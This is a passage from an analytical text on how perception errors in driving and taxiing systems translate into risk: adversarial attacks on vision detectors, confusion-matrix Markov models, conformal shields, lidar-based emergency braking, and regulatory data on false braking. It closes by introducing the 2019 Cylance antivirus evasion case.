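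Simulators can reproduce road speeds and traffic, but they usually assume that the attack reaches the sensor. Sahu and colleagues blurred the images in software instead of aiming sound at a moving car's camera through wind and engine noise. Their results therefore show what could happen if the attack worked, not how easily somebody could carry it out. The simulated stop-sign tests were more realistic because they used measurements of real printed signs, but they covered only sunny weather and attackers who knew the detector's internal workings.

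The commercial cars drove at only 5 mph, and the researchers watched only their displays. None of these system-level experiments measured the braking or steering of a full-size car at road speed. Such tests would be dangerous, but without them the most important link, between perception errors and the car's movement, remains untested under those conditions.

### Defences

If a car remembers the signs it detects, attacks that hide real signs should be easier to defend against than attacks that show it fake ones. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of commercial cars that a defence against hiding has to work only once as the car approaches, while a defence against faking has to work throughout the approach.

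One defense is to check the camera against another source. Lidar can confirm that something the size of a pedestrian is in the road, whatever is printed on the person's shirt, and a map can record where the stop signs are. Neither is foolproof, since a map can be out of date, but an attacker would have to mislead the second source as well as the camera. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading US car brands that offered camera-based sign recognition, and 12 of them gave no indication that they combined it with anything else.

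Another defence is to redesign the signs. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, used an optimisation method to choose new symbols and colours that are harder for an attacker to disguise. Combined with training on altered images, the new designs gave up to 25% higher accuracy under attack than existing methods. People recognised signs designed against one kind of attack as well as standard signs, and those designed against another kind slightly less well. The tests covered seven symbols in computer-generated images and measured only the classifier, so the benefit to a moving car is unknown. Road authorities would also have to replace many signs.

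Sahu and colleagues instead built a detector for the attacks. It compares the views from three cameras with each other and with the previous frame, and it classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. However, they had trained it on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and they assumed the attacker did not know about the detector.

The detector's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms in testing, but only 1,780 of the test examples were free of attacks. If those examples were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, or roughly two false alarms a minute at 20 frames per second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could make the car stop safely, but they did not connect the detector to the car. If they did, false alarms would cause unnecessary stops, and an attacker who only wanted to halt the car could set off the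 alarm on purpose.

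## Camera-guided runway taxiing: calculating risk from a classifier's error rates

Driving tests and simulations show what a vehicle does after particular perception errors, but engineers have to repeat them for every new situation. Engineers can instead measure how often a classifier makes each kind of error and use those rates to calculate how likely the vehicle is to end up somewhere dangerous. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line, which changes the next image.

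This loop is hard to analyse directly because the same position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and marks on the ground. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. This substitute is a perception error model, which reproduces the mistakes of perception software without processing images. The Markov chain that Piazzoni and colleagues used for missed vehicles is another example.

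### From a confusion matrix to a risk

TaxiNet outputs a distance in metres and an angle in degrees. To turn it into a classifier, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway's 16-metre width into five positions and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees on either side. The aircraft fails if it goes more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

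They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer. This is the confusion matrix for heading:

| True heading | Labelled left | Labelled straight | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

TaxiNet classified 70% of the headings correctly, but the calculation uses the individual rows of its confusion matrix, each of which covers one true heading. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each label for that heading. For example, an aircraft pointing straight ahead is labeled "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021.

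These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. The state is the aircraft's true position and heading. At each step, the model draws one label for position and one for heading from the matching rows. The controller uses the labels to choose a steering command, and a simple rule for the aircraft's motion gives the new state. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end off the taxiway. This takes a fraction of a second, and the result is exact for the model but not necessarily for a real aircraft.

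### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

A smaller, invented example shows why the rows matter. The taxiway has only three positions: left, centre and right. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right when the label is "left", one position to the left when it is "right", and straight ahead when it is "centre". The table gives the percentage of images that each of two classifiers labels left, centre and right, in that order.

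| True position | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80 / 18 / 2 | 80 / 2 / 18 |
| Centre | 10 / 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
| Right | 2 / 18 / 80 | 18 / 2 / 80 |

Both classifiers are right 80% of the time in every position, so they have the same accuracy on any mix of test images. But classifier A mostly mistakes an edge for the centre, which leaves the aircraft where it is, while classifier B mostly mistakes one edge for the other, so the controller steers the aircraft off the taxiway.

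An aircraft that starts in the centre moves to an edge on its first move with probability 0.20. With classifier A, it leaves the taxiway on the second move with probability 0.02, so the risk after two moves is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%. With classifier B, the risk is 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6%.

For longer runs, let c be the probability that the aircraft is in the centre and e the probability that it is at either edge. Each move changes them to

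c′ = 0.8c + 0.8e

e′ = 0.2c + s × e,

where s is the chance that the classifier labels an edge as the centre (0.18 for A and 0.02 for B). The probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway is 1 − c − e. After ten moves, it is 3.5% with classifier A and 25% with classifier B.

### Why TaxiNet drifts to the right

Păsăreanu and colleagues published their risk results as graphs. Recalculating them from the model code in the extended version of the paper gives a probability of about 0.9% that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves, and roughly 21% within about 30 steps, the longest runs they examined. About 99% of these departures are over the right-hand edge.

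The heading errors help explain this. TaxiNet labels an aircraft pointing straight ahead as pointing left 30% of the time, and the controller may respond by steering right. Once the aircraft is pointing right, TaxiNet labels it correctly only 52% of the time. It labels it as pointing left 11% of the time, which can lead the controller to steer even further right.

The paper says that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left side of the centre line for the right. This seems true of position. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives TaxiNet's error rates for three positions, and the network never confuses left with right. It labels a centred aircraft correctly in 96% of images, but it labels an aircraft on the left as centred in 68% and one on the right as centred in 40%. These errors resemble classifier A's, since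 they delay a correction without reversing it. TaxiNet also mistook a right heading for a left one in 211 images, and those errors are closer to classifier B's.

Some errors do no harm. Păsăreanu's 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gave the example of an aircraft that is on the right and pointing right. The system can still stay safe if the network labels the aircraft as centred but pointing right, or as on the right but pointing straight. Păsăreanu suggested that engineers could tolerate harmless errors in training and concentrate on the dangerous ones.

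The paper argues that a short run is enough for the analysis because the system only steers between waypoints, which a separate planning layer sets. The risk over one short stretch is small, but an aircraft passes many waypoints. If each stretch had a 0.9% risk and the aircraft started each one centred, the risk over ten stretches would be about 9%. Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices.

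### A guard that rejects doubtful outputs

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects an output before the controller can act on it. They extracted rules from TaxiNet's internal values. These rules tend to hold when TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards the output and takes another picture. After a set number of consecutive rejections, it aborts and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

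The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or about 18%. The researchers built new confusion matrices from the remaining images and repeated the calculation. By the same recalculation as before, the risk of leaving the taxiway fell from about 0.9% to 0.4% for three moves, and from roughly 21% to 14% for the longest runs, which is still far too high for an aircraft.

The calculated abort probability is tiny, at around one in a million. This figure depends heavily on how many rejections the system allows and on the assumption that each new picture has an 82% chance of passing, whatever happened to earlier ones. If the system allows three rejections, the chance of an abort at any one reading is 0.179³, or about 0.6%, and the chance over 30 readings is 16%. If it allows eight, the chance at one reading is about one in a million. But rejections, like missed detections, probably tend to repeat.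 If one rejection makes the next 90% likely, the chance of eight in a row is about 9%.

The model also keeps the aircraft's state fixed while the system takes more pictures, so it doesn't account for the effects of the delay. At 5 metres per second and ten pictures a second, a real aircraft would roll half a metre for each extra picture.

In the same talk, Păsăreanu described a stricter monitor that does not use error rates. It assumes the network can be arbitrarily wrong and stops the aircraft whenever the labels break a condition that guarantees safety. This works even in situations that the test images did not cover, but it can also stop an aircraft that is in no danger.

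### The assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested the effect of lighting with separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The probability of failure was low in bright conditions, and the analysis showed that safety depended on the lighting. A single matrix for all the images would have hidden this difference.

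Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish changes in the positions an aircraft visits from changes in the network's error rates at each position. A new controller may take the aircraft to different positions, which changes the network's overall accuracy but not its error rates at each position. Calculations based on the rows of a confusion matrix, which contain these rates, remain valid with a new controller but not with new weather or a dirty lens, which change the rates themselves.

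Error rates estimated from a limited number of images are uncertain even if conditions stay the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but the software could finish only the shortest runs within two hours. Their calculation also left out label errors that never occurred in their data. TaxiNet labelled none of the 2,101 images of the aircraft pointing left as pointing right, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the three-position example, confusing the two sides is the only error that takes the aircraft off the taxiway, so the rarest errors in a confusion matrix can matter most.

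The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. The model draws a new label at each step without regard to the previous error, although real errors often repeat. With classifier A, the risk after two moves was 0.4%. If a wrong label in the centre has a 90% chance of repeating on the next image, making the controller steer the same way twice, that risk rises to 0.20 × 0.9 = 18%. The TaxiNet model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other, but a dark image could easily make both estimates wrong.

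Finally, the real controller and aircraft have to behave like the model. A model with 15 combinations of position and heading leaves out any error that does not change the class. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a more realistic version of the task, in which position and heading vary continuously and the steering depends on the estimated values of both. A position estimate that is wrong by one metre then changes the steering even if it falls in the right class.

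Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their result as an average-case analysis. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a worst-case analysis. It sets a limit on the error in the estimates and assumes that the errors are always the most harmful ones within that limit. It then calculates the starting states from which the aircraft is certain to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. This needs no assumption about independence, but the guarantee fails if a real error exceeds the limit.

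### Designing a controller for missed detections

A perception error model can also help engineers design the controller. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, did this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one ahead. In their model, a Markov chain switches between detecting the car ahead and missing it, and random noise distorts the measurements. Unlike the taxiing model, this model allows an error to last.

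In the milder setting, the system on average detected the car ahead for two seconds and then missed it for a quarter of a second, so it missed the car about 11% of the time. In the harsher setting, normal detection lasted only a third of a second on average, and the system missed the car 43% of the time.

Yan and colleagues calculated separate controller settings for detections and misses. While the system detects the car ahead, the controller corrects both the distance and the difference in speed. While the system misses the car, the controller corrects only the difference in speed.

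They compared this controller in simulation with a rule-based one, a learned one and the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car. All four coped when misses were rare and the car ahead kept a constant speed. When misses were frequent and the car ahead kept speeding up and slowing down, only the new controller remained stable. Among the other three, there were collisions after about four and seven seconds.

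The comparison favours the new controller, because Yan and colleagues designed it for the kind of error the simulation produced. They also assumed that when the camera fails to detect the other car, the system still has a noisy measurement of that car's speed, which the camera would not normally provide in that case. As they acknowledge, the method requires the error rates in advance, though these may vary with weather, traffic and light.

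Their mathematical guarantee limits the long-run average of the squared error in distance and speed, not the probability of a collision. Suppose the limit is 1 for a car that aims to stay 5 metres behind another. The distance could still be wrong by 5 metres or more up to 1/25 (4%) of the time, and the cars would touch if an error that large shortened the gap.

### Conformal prediction: several labels instead of one

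The guard in the taxiing study either accepts a label or rejects it. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 95%.

To build the sets, the engineer takes calibration images that the network did not see in training and records the score the network gave each image's true label. The engineer then finds a cut-off that about 95% of these scores reach, with a small correction for the number of images. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15 and the scores are 0.60 for left, 0.30 for centre and 0.10 for right, the set is {left, centre}. The scores do not have to be calibrated probabilities, because the cut-off comes from images with known answers.

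The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of conditions in no particular order. It also holds only on average over all images. If 90% of the images show a centred aircraft, the sets could contain the true label 99% of the time in the centre but only 59% at the edges, and the overall rate would still be 95%.

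### Acting safely for every label in the set

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used these sets of possible states to restrict what a taxiing controller may do. They first calculated a shield, which lists the actions allowed in each true state. The shield allows an action if the chance of failure within the next five steps is below a threshold, assuming that the system perceives its state correctly and chooses well from then on. When the network returns a set of possible states, the controller may take only the actions that the shield allows in all of them.

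In the three-position example, the set {left, centre} rules out steering left, because that would take an aircraft at the left edge off the taxiway. The aircraft can still go straight or steer right. Sometimes no action is safe for every position and heading in the set. If the aircraft might be near the left edge pointing left or near the right edge pointing right, it needs to turn right in the first case and left in the second. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and they ended a run when it happened. A real system could take another picture, stop or alert a person.

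The test used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft, with 5,500 camera images and 15 possible states. It compared the method with a shield that used only the network's single best label. Using sets generally reduced the chance of failure. When the sets were designed to contain the truth 95% of the time, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the single-label shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Part of the drop in failures at these settings occurred because a robot that is stuck can no longer leave the taxiway.

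A 95% rate also applies to one image at a time, so the chance that every set contains the truth is much lower over a whole run. If the errors were independent, all 30 sets in a 30-step run would contain the truth only 21% of the time. With a rate of 99.5% per image, they would do so 86% of the time. These figures don't measure the risk of failure, because a set that misses the truth does not always lead to a dangerous action.

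Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the risk over a whole run, but only for a system that perceives perfectly and never gets stuck. If each action is allowed a failure risk of up to λ, the total risk after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ at 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, that limit is 96% after 30 steps. The actual risk may be far lower, but one can't tell from the formula.

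The shield can also break the guarantee for the sets because it changes which positions the robot visits, so the images may no longer resemble the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating the process, but they leave this for future work.

Scarbro and Mangal's later method avoids the problem by using the rows of the confusion matrix again. It puts a confidence interval around each error rate, then uses the whole history of labels and actions to calculate a range for the probability that the aircraft is in each position. In one of their examples, the probability of being in the only state where an action is safe is between 54% and 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it blocks the action if the engineer requires at least 60%.

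The method improved safety over existing ones in four simulated tasks, including taxiing. Its intervals account for the limited number of test images, but not for weather missing from those images. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible error rates instead of covering them all, lacks that guarantee.

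## Emergency braking that does not depend on the object's class

The taxiing studies still used the classifier for steering and tried to measure or limit the harm from its errors. Another approach is to stop relying on the classifier in emergencies. A car can avoid hitting an object in its lane without identifying it as a cyclist, a mattress or a parked van. Driscoll made a similar point about Tempe.

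*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) expresses this idea mathematically. A car has to reach its destination without entering the area that any obstacle occupies. Avoiding each of these areas is the same as avoiding their combined area, so the car needs a map of occupied ground but does not have to identify the obstacles. For each obstacle, it needs only the distance to it and the line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting it.

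The argument is sound for stationary objects. For moving objects, it depends on the car predicting which ground will be occupied a few seconds from now, which is easier when the object's class is known. Bansal and colleagues accept that classes help with prediction and smooth driving, and claim only that collision avoidance is possible without them.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is an older control-engineering design with three parts. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs well, although nobody can prove that it is always safe. A second controller does much less but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A switching rule transfers control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to cause harm, and must do so early enough for the simple controller to prevent that harm.

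Perception Simplex applies this design to obstacle detection. The complex part, which Bansal and colleagues call the mission layer, is Apollo 5.0 with its neural networks. The simple part, the safety layer, finds obstacles from lidar points by geometry alone. Whenever either layer updates its detections, the switching rule goes through the safety layer's obstacles one by one:

1. If the mission layer has also detected the obstacle, the rule ignores it.
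2. If the mission layer has missed it, the rule checks whether the car and the obstacle could be in the same place before the car has had time to stop.
3. If they could, the car brakes.

The first step keeps the car from stopping constantly. The second step checks for a collision on the assumption that the obstacle may accelerate as hard as it can. Suppose a pedestrian can accelerate at 1 m/s². A car at 20 m/s (45 mph) needs about 2.7 seconds to stop at 7.5 m/s², and a pedestrian starting from rest could move 3.6 metres in that time. If the second step applied to every obstacle, the car would brake for anyone standing within 3.6 metres of its path, which on many streets means most people on the sidewalk.

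The drawback is that the safety layer does nothing about an obstacle that the mission layer has detected but handles badly. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until the mission layer detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this design because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot make that choice.

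They also list the Tempe crash among four fatal crashes in which the software missed or ignored an obstacle. But their design would probably not have braked for Elaine Herzberg. Uber's software tracked her until the impact but predicted her path wrongly, so the design's first step would have skipped her.

### When the lidar check is certain to work

The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. In each horizontal direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which should hit the road, and calculates the slope between each point and the next one up. The slope is near 0° along a flat road and near 90° up the back of a car. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point and all the points above it as an obstacle.

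Bansal and colleagues proved when the algorithm detects an upright obstacle on level ground. If two beams hit the obstacle, the algorithm always detects it, because the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in two steps and at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits, the algorithm detects the obstacle only if the slope from the last point on the road to the point where the beam hits exceeds 10°. They extended the proof to sloping obstacles, sloping ground, obstacles with a gap underneath and small measurement errors.

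The proof depends on several conditions:

- Every beam has to return from the first solid surface it meets. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 cm at 75 metres for the lidar in their road data.
- At least one beam has to hit the road in front of the obstacle. The first such point was 6.7 metres from the roof-mounted lidar, so closer obstacles need extra sensors lower down. A person under the bumper, as in the Cruise crash, is well inside this gap.
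- Nobody is feeding the lidar false signals. Bansal and colleagues exclude such attacks.

With that lidar, any object at least half a metre tall was certain to be detected at distances up to 75 metres. Few road users are shorter than that, though someone lying in the road may be.

### A speed limit from the stopping distance

A guaranteed detection range is useful only if the car can stop within it. Let D be that range minus a safety margin, a the car's hardest safe braking and L the longest delay before braking starts. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. Setting the sum equal to D gives the highest safe speed:

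v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, representing the back of a sedan. This gave a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. Working backwards from that speed gives a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a nominal range of 100 metres. The simulated lidar had half as many lasers as the one in the road data, so the gaps between its beams were wider.

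The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic, since the paper's measurements show worst cases of 0.038 seconds for finding obstacles and 0.010 seconds for comparing the two layers. Using these two figures instead lowers the speed limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s (39 mph). Weather matters much more. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres gives a limit of about 27 mph. At 1 metre, the beams would not even reach the road, so there is no guarantee at any speed.

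The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It does not cover someone who steps out from between parked cars, although braking would still reduce the impact speed.

### The test results

Bansal and colleagues first ran the algorithm on recorded lidar data from 16 clear-weather drives in a public Waymo dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the roof lidar and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched the algorithm's output to 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all. In 153 cases the dataset's label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two pieces.

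This is a good result, but the number of obstacles overstates its strength. The dataset counts the same obstacle again in every frame (the ten split cases were all one vehicle), so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests. Even 7,565 independent tests with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in 2,500.

The second test was a simulation in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. Bansal and colleagues deleted the stationary vehicle from the mission layer's output and compared the results with those of a car that braked fully from the start. Below the 17.71 m/s limit, the outcomes were identical, so the safety layer prevented every collision that braking could prevent. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer had more collisions than the car that braked fully from the start. All 2,400 runs used the same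 simple scene, and only three of the eight speeds were below the limit.

Neither test measured how often Perception Simplex's safety layer would brake unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues report that some false detections in the fast runs made the car brake early, which happened to help, and that others caused a little extra braking in a separate run with an obstacle in the next lane. The proof guarantees against missed obstacles, but it does not cover false detections because it leaves out the steps that filter them.

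### False braking in production cars

A checker that brakes too often may end up not braking at all, because drivers switch it off or engineers weaken it, as Uber did with action suppression. Automatic emergency braking, of the kind that Uber switched off in its Volvo, shows this problem outside the laboratory. Many of these systems classify objects, so they don't directly test class-independent braking, but they involve the same trade-off between missing real obstacles and braking for ones that aren't there. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers now fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US.

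NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the emergency braking system had braked unexpectedly. By April 2024, when it upgraded the investigation, the agency had received 1,294 complaints directly from consumers, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Carrier Management (2024) reported larger totals of 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, because these included reports from other sources, such as Honda.

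The table compares that case with one covering two more Honda models (NHTSA, 2025) and with an investigation of "phantom braking" in Teslas, which NHTSA closed (NHTSA, 2026).

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V | about 3 million | 2,876 | about 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
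| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |

The Tesla reports concern cruise control and driver assistance, which NHTSA treats as separate from emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Teslas had far more reports per vehicle than Hondas but no known crashes, which suggests that the force of false braking affects crash risk more than its frequency does. Report counts are a crude measure because they depend on publicity and on how each company records complaints, and a driver whose car brakes for no reason on an empty road may never report it.

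Honda initially told the agency that some customers might not understand the system's limits. Many of the customers complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal. In July 2026, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), a Honda notice to its dealers, attributed unexpected deceleration in some 2017–2020 vehicles to "software programming issues". Honda said its updates changed when the driver-assistance systems slow the car, or by how much.

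### The federal standard and its false-activation tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. The system must work at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must avoid contact with the test vehicle or dummy.

Only two of the tests concern false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if the system adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking.

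Carmakers objected that the no-contact rule would cause more false braking, because a car that must never touch the dummy has to brake earlier, on weaker evidence. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, simulated a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction and found that the car would have to react within 0.35 seconds. A human driver following behind could not react that fast. Volkswagen added that pedestrians often change course on their own, which would make some early braking unnecessary.

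NHTSA rejected these objections in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), calling them speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false braking would increase. But the agency had no data on this either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. It estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so the harm from extra false braking would have to reach at least 16 times those costs to cancel the rule's net benefit. This wide margin makes the rule easy to defend overall, but it is little help in predicting how often a given car will brake for nothing.

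NHTSA did estimate the harm from the opposite error, braking too little. Toyota and Volkswagen asked it to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which the agency calculated would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians a year, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death. It also conceded that its two false-activation tests were not comprehensive. It relies on investigations and recalls to catch the false activations those tests miss, and these begin only after drivers have had the problem. The agency also refused carmakers' request to let drivers switch the system off. This protects people who would otherwise disable it, but an owner whose car brakes for no reason can only have it repaired.

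The standard is not yet in force. Its compliance date is September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 1, 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, but the proposal must still go through a 60-day comment period. The agency justified the change by saying that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called it "an unnecessary delay". The agency is now asking the public for data on false braking, which neither side had in 2024.

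### A checker that shares the failing input

Emergency braking is supposed to stop the car when other software has made a mistake. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, from December 2025, tested in simulation whether it still does so when the mistake is in perception. The study covered a simple emergency braking controller, which braked hard when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and a simple adaptive cruise controller, which kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Both received positions and speeds from an object tracker and had no access to the lidar points.

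The researchers did not simulate the attacks themselves. They altered the detector's output to reproduce the errors that such attacks cause.

| Error in the detector's output | Result |
|---|---|
| Car ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 seconds | Collision in 27.3% of highway runs |
| Phantom object appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Braking starts 0.5 seconds late on average |
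| Distance underestimated | 46.2% more emergency braking |
| Object flickers between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

In most cases of false braking, the phantom object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Without injected errors, the same controllers had no collisions in the four types of scene for which the study reports collision results. The controllers behaved as designed throughout, and the fault was in their input.

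Three small changes to the controllers together reduced collisions across all scenes by 68.9% and false braking by 54.1%. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Limiting how quickly the braking force could change stopped the repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5% of the affected runs. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs but made trips 6.8% longer.

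These figures are approximate at best. In the runs without errors, the study reports emergency braking in 6.1% of cases but a minimum time to collision of 1.6 seconds, which should never have triggered a system set to brake at 1.2 seconds. It also reports that braking in those runs never exceeded 6.0 m/s², but that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of them. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, because a controller that brakes for objects on a list cannot brake for one that is missing from it.

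A downstream checker can therefore stop the effects of an upstream error only if it does not depend on the input that failed. The emergency braking in the study could have prevented a crash when the planner drove too close to the car ahead, but not when the detector had stopped detecting that car. The three changes made better use of the same faulty list, but roughly a third of the collisions remained.

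Perception Simplex meets the condition for errors in the neural network, because its safety layer reads the lidar points directly, but not for errors in the lidar itself. False points could enter both layers, and the safety layer may be easier for an attacker to fool, since a few points at the right height can count as an obstacle even if they do not resemble a car. Under the rule, the car brakes for obstacles that the mission layer has not detected, so a false obstacle that appears only in the safety layer would still stop the car.

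As with Waymo's remote workers, a second check helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the first. If fog causes a tenth of the detector's misses and also keeps the checker from detecting objects, the checker cannot catch that tenth, however well it works in clear weather.

### Three ways to reduce false braking

Requiring evidence to persist is the simplest remedy, and the study's three-frame rule shows that it works against brief phantoms. It does not stop longer-lasting ones, such as the one that Kaul and colleagues found a system tracking for 19 seconds. It also delays braking for real obstacles, which increases L in the Perception Simplex formula. With the simulated lidar, waiting an extra 0.3 seconds lowers the safe speed from about 40 mph to 35, and waiting a full second, the length of Uber's action suppression, lowers it to 26. A car can safely wait for more evidence if it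 drives slowly enough, but Uber's car did not slow down to compensate for its delay.

Instead of waiting until it has confirmed an object, a car can brake in proportion to its certainty. A car at 20 m/s that brakes immediately at 7.5 m/s² stops in about 27 metres. If it waits one second to make sure, it needs 47 metres. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during that second, it needs 41 metres, recovering about 6 of the 20 metres added by waiting. The Tesla reports suggest that drivers usually cope with a mild false slowdown, and slowing down early produced the study's largest reported cut in highway collisions. But certainty is hard to estimate. A classifier's score is a poor guide unless it is calibrated, and Depth Clustering gives no score. The study instead used unstable detections as the sign of doubt, although an object that vanishes completely and stays hidden may not produce any.

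Of the three remedies, only separate sensors can give the checker a different input. How much they help depends on how the car combines them. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a phantom in 1% of clear scenes, with independent errors. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, phantoms fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to about 2%. If it brakes when either does, misses fall to 0.01%, but phantoms rise to about 2%. Perception Simplex works the second way, which suits a design meant to prevent misses but leaves it exposed to phantoms. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both errors to about 0.03%, but it requires more hardware, and all three sensors must stay independent.

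Tesla instead replaced its combination of radar and cameras with cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in the phantom-braking data matched that change, and many drivers reported shadows on a sunny road, which can mislead a camera but not a radar. Tesla responded with software updates in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, so better software may have made up for much of the loss of radar, although fading publicity probably also reduced complaints.

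## Cylance, 2019: malware given a safe score

Antivirus software faces much the same trade-off as emergency braking, since it can miss real threats or stop harmless programs. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for companies, relied mainly on a machine-learning model to tell them apart. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that text from a video game could make the product rate known malware as safe and let it run.

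### From features to permission to run

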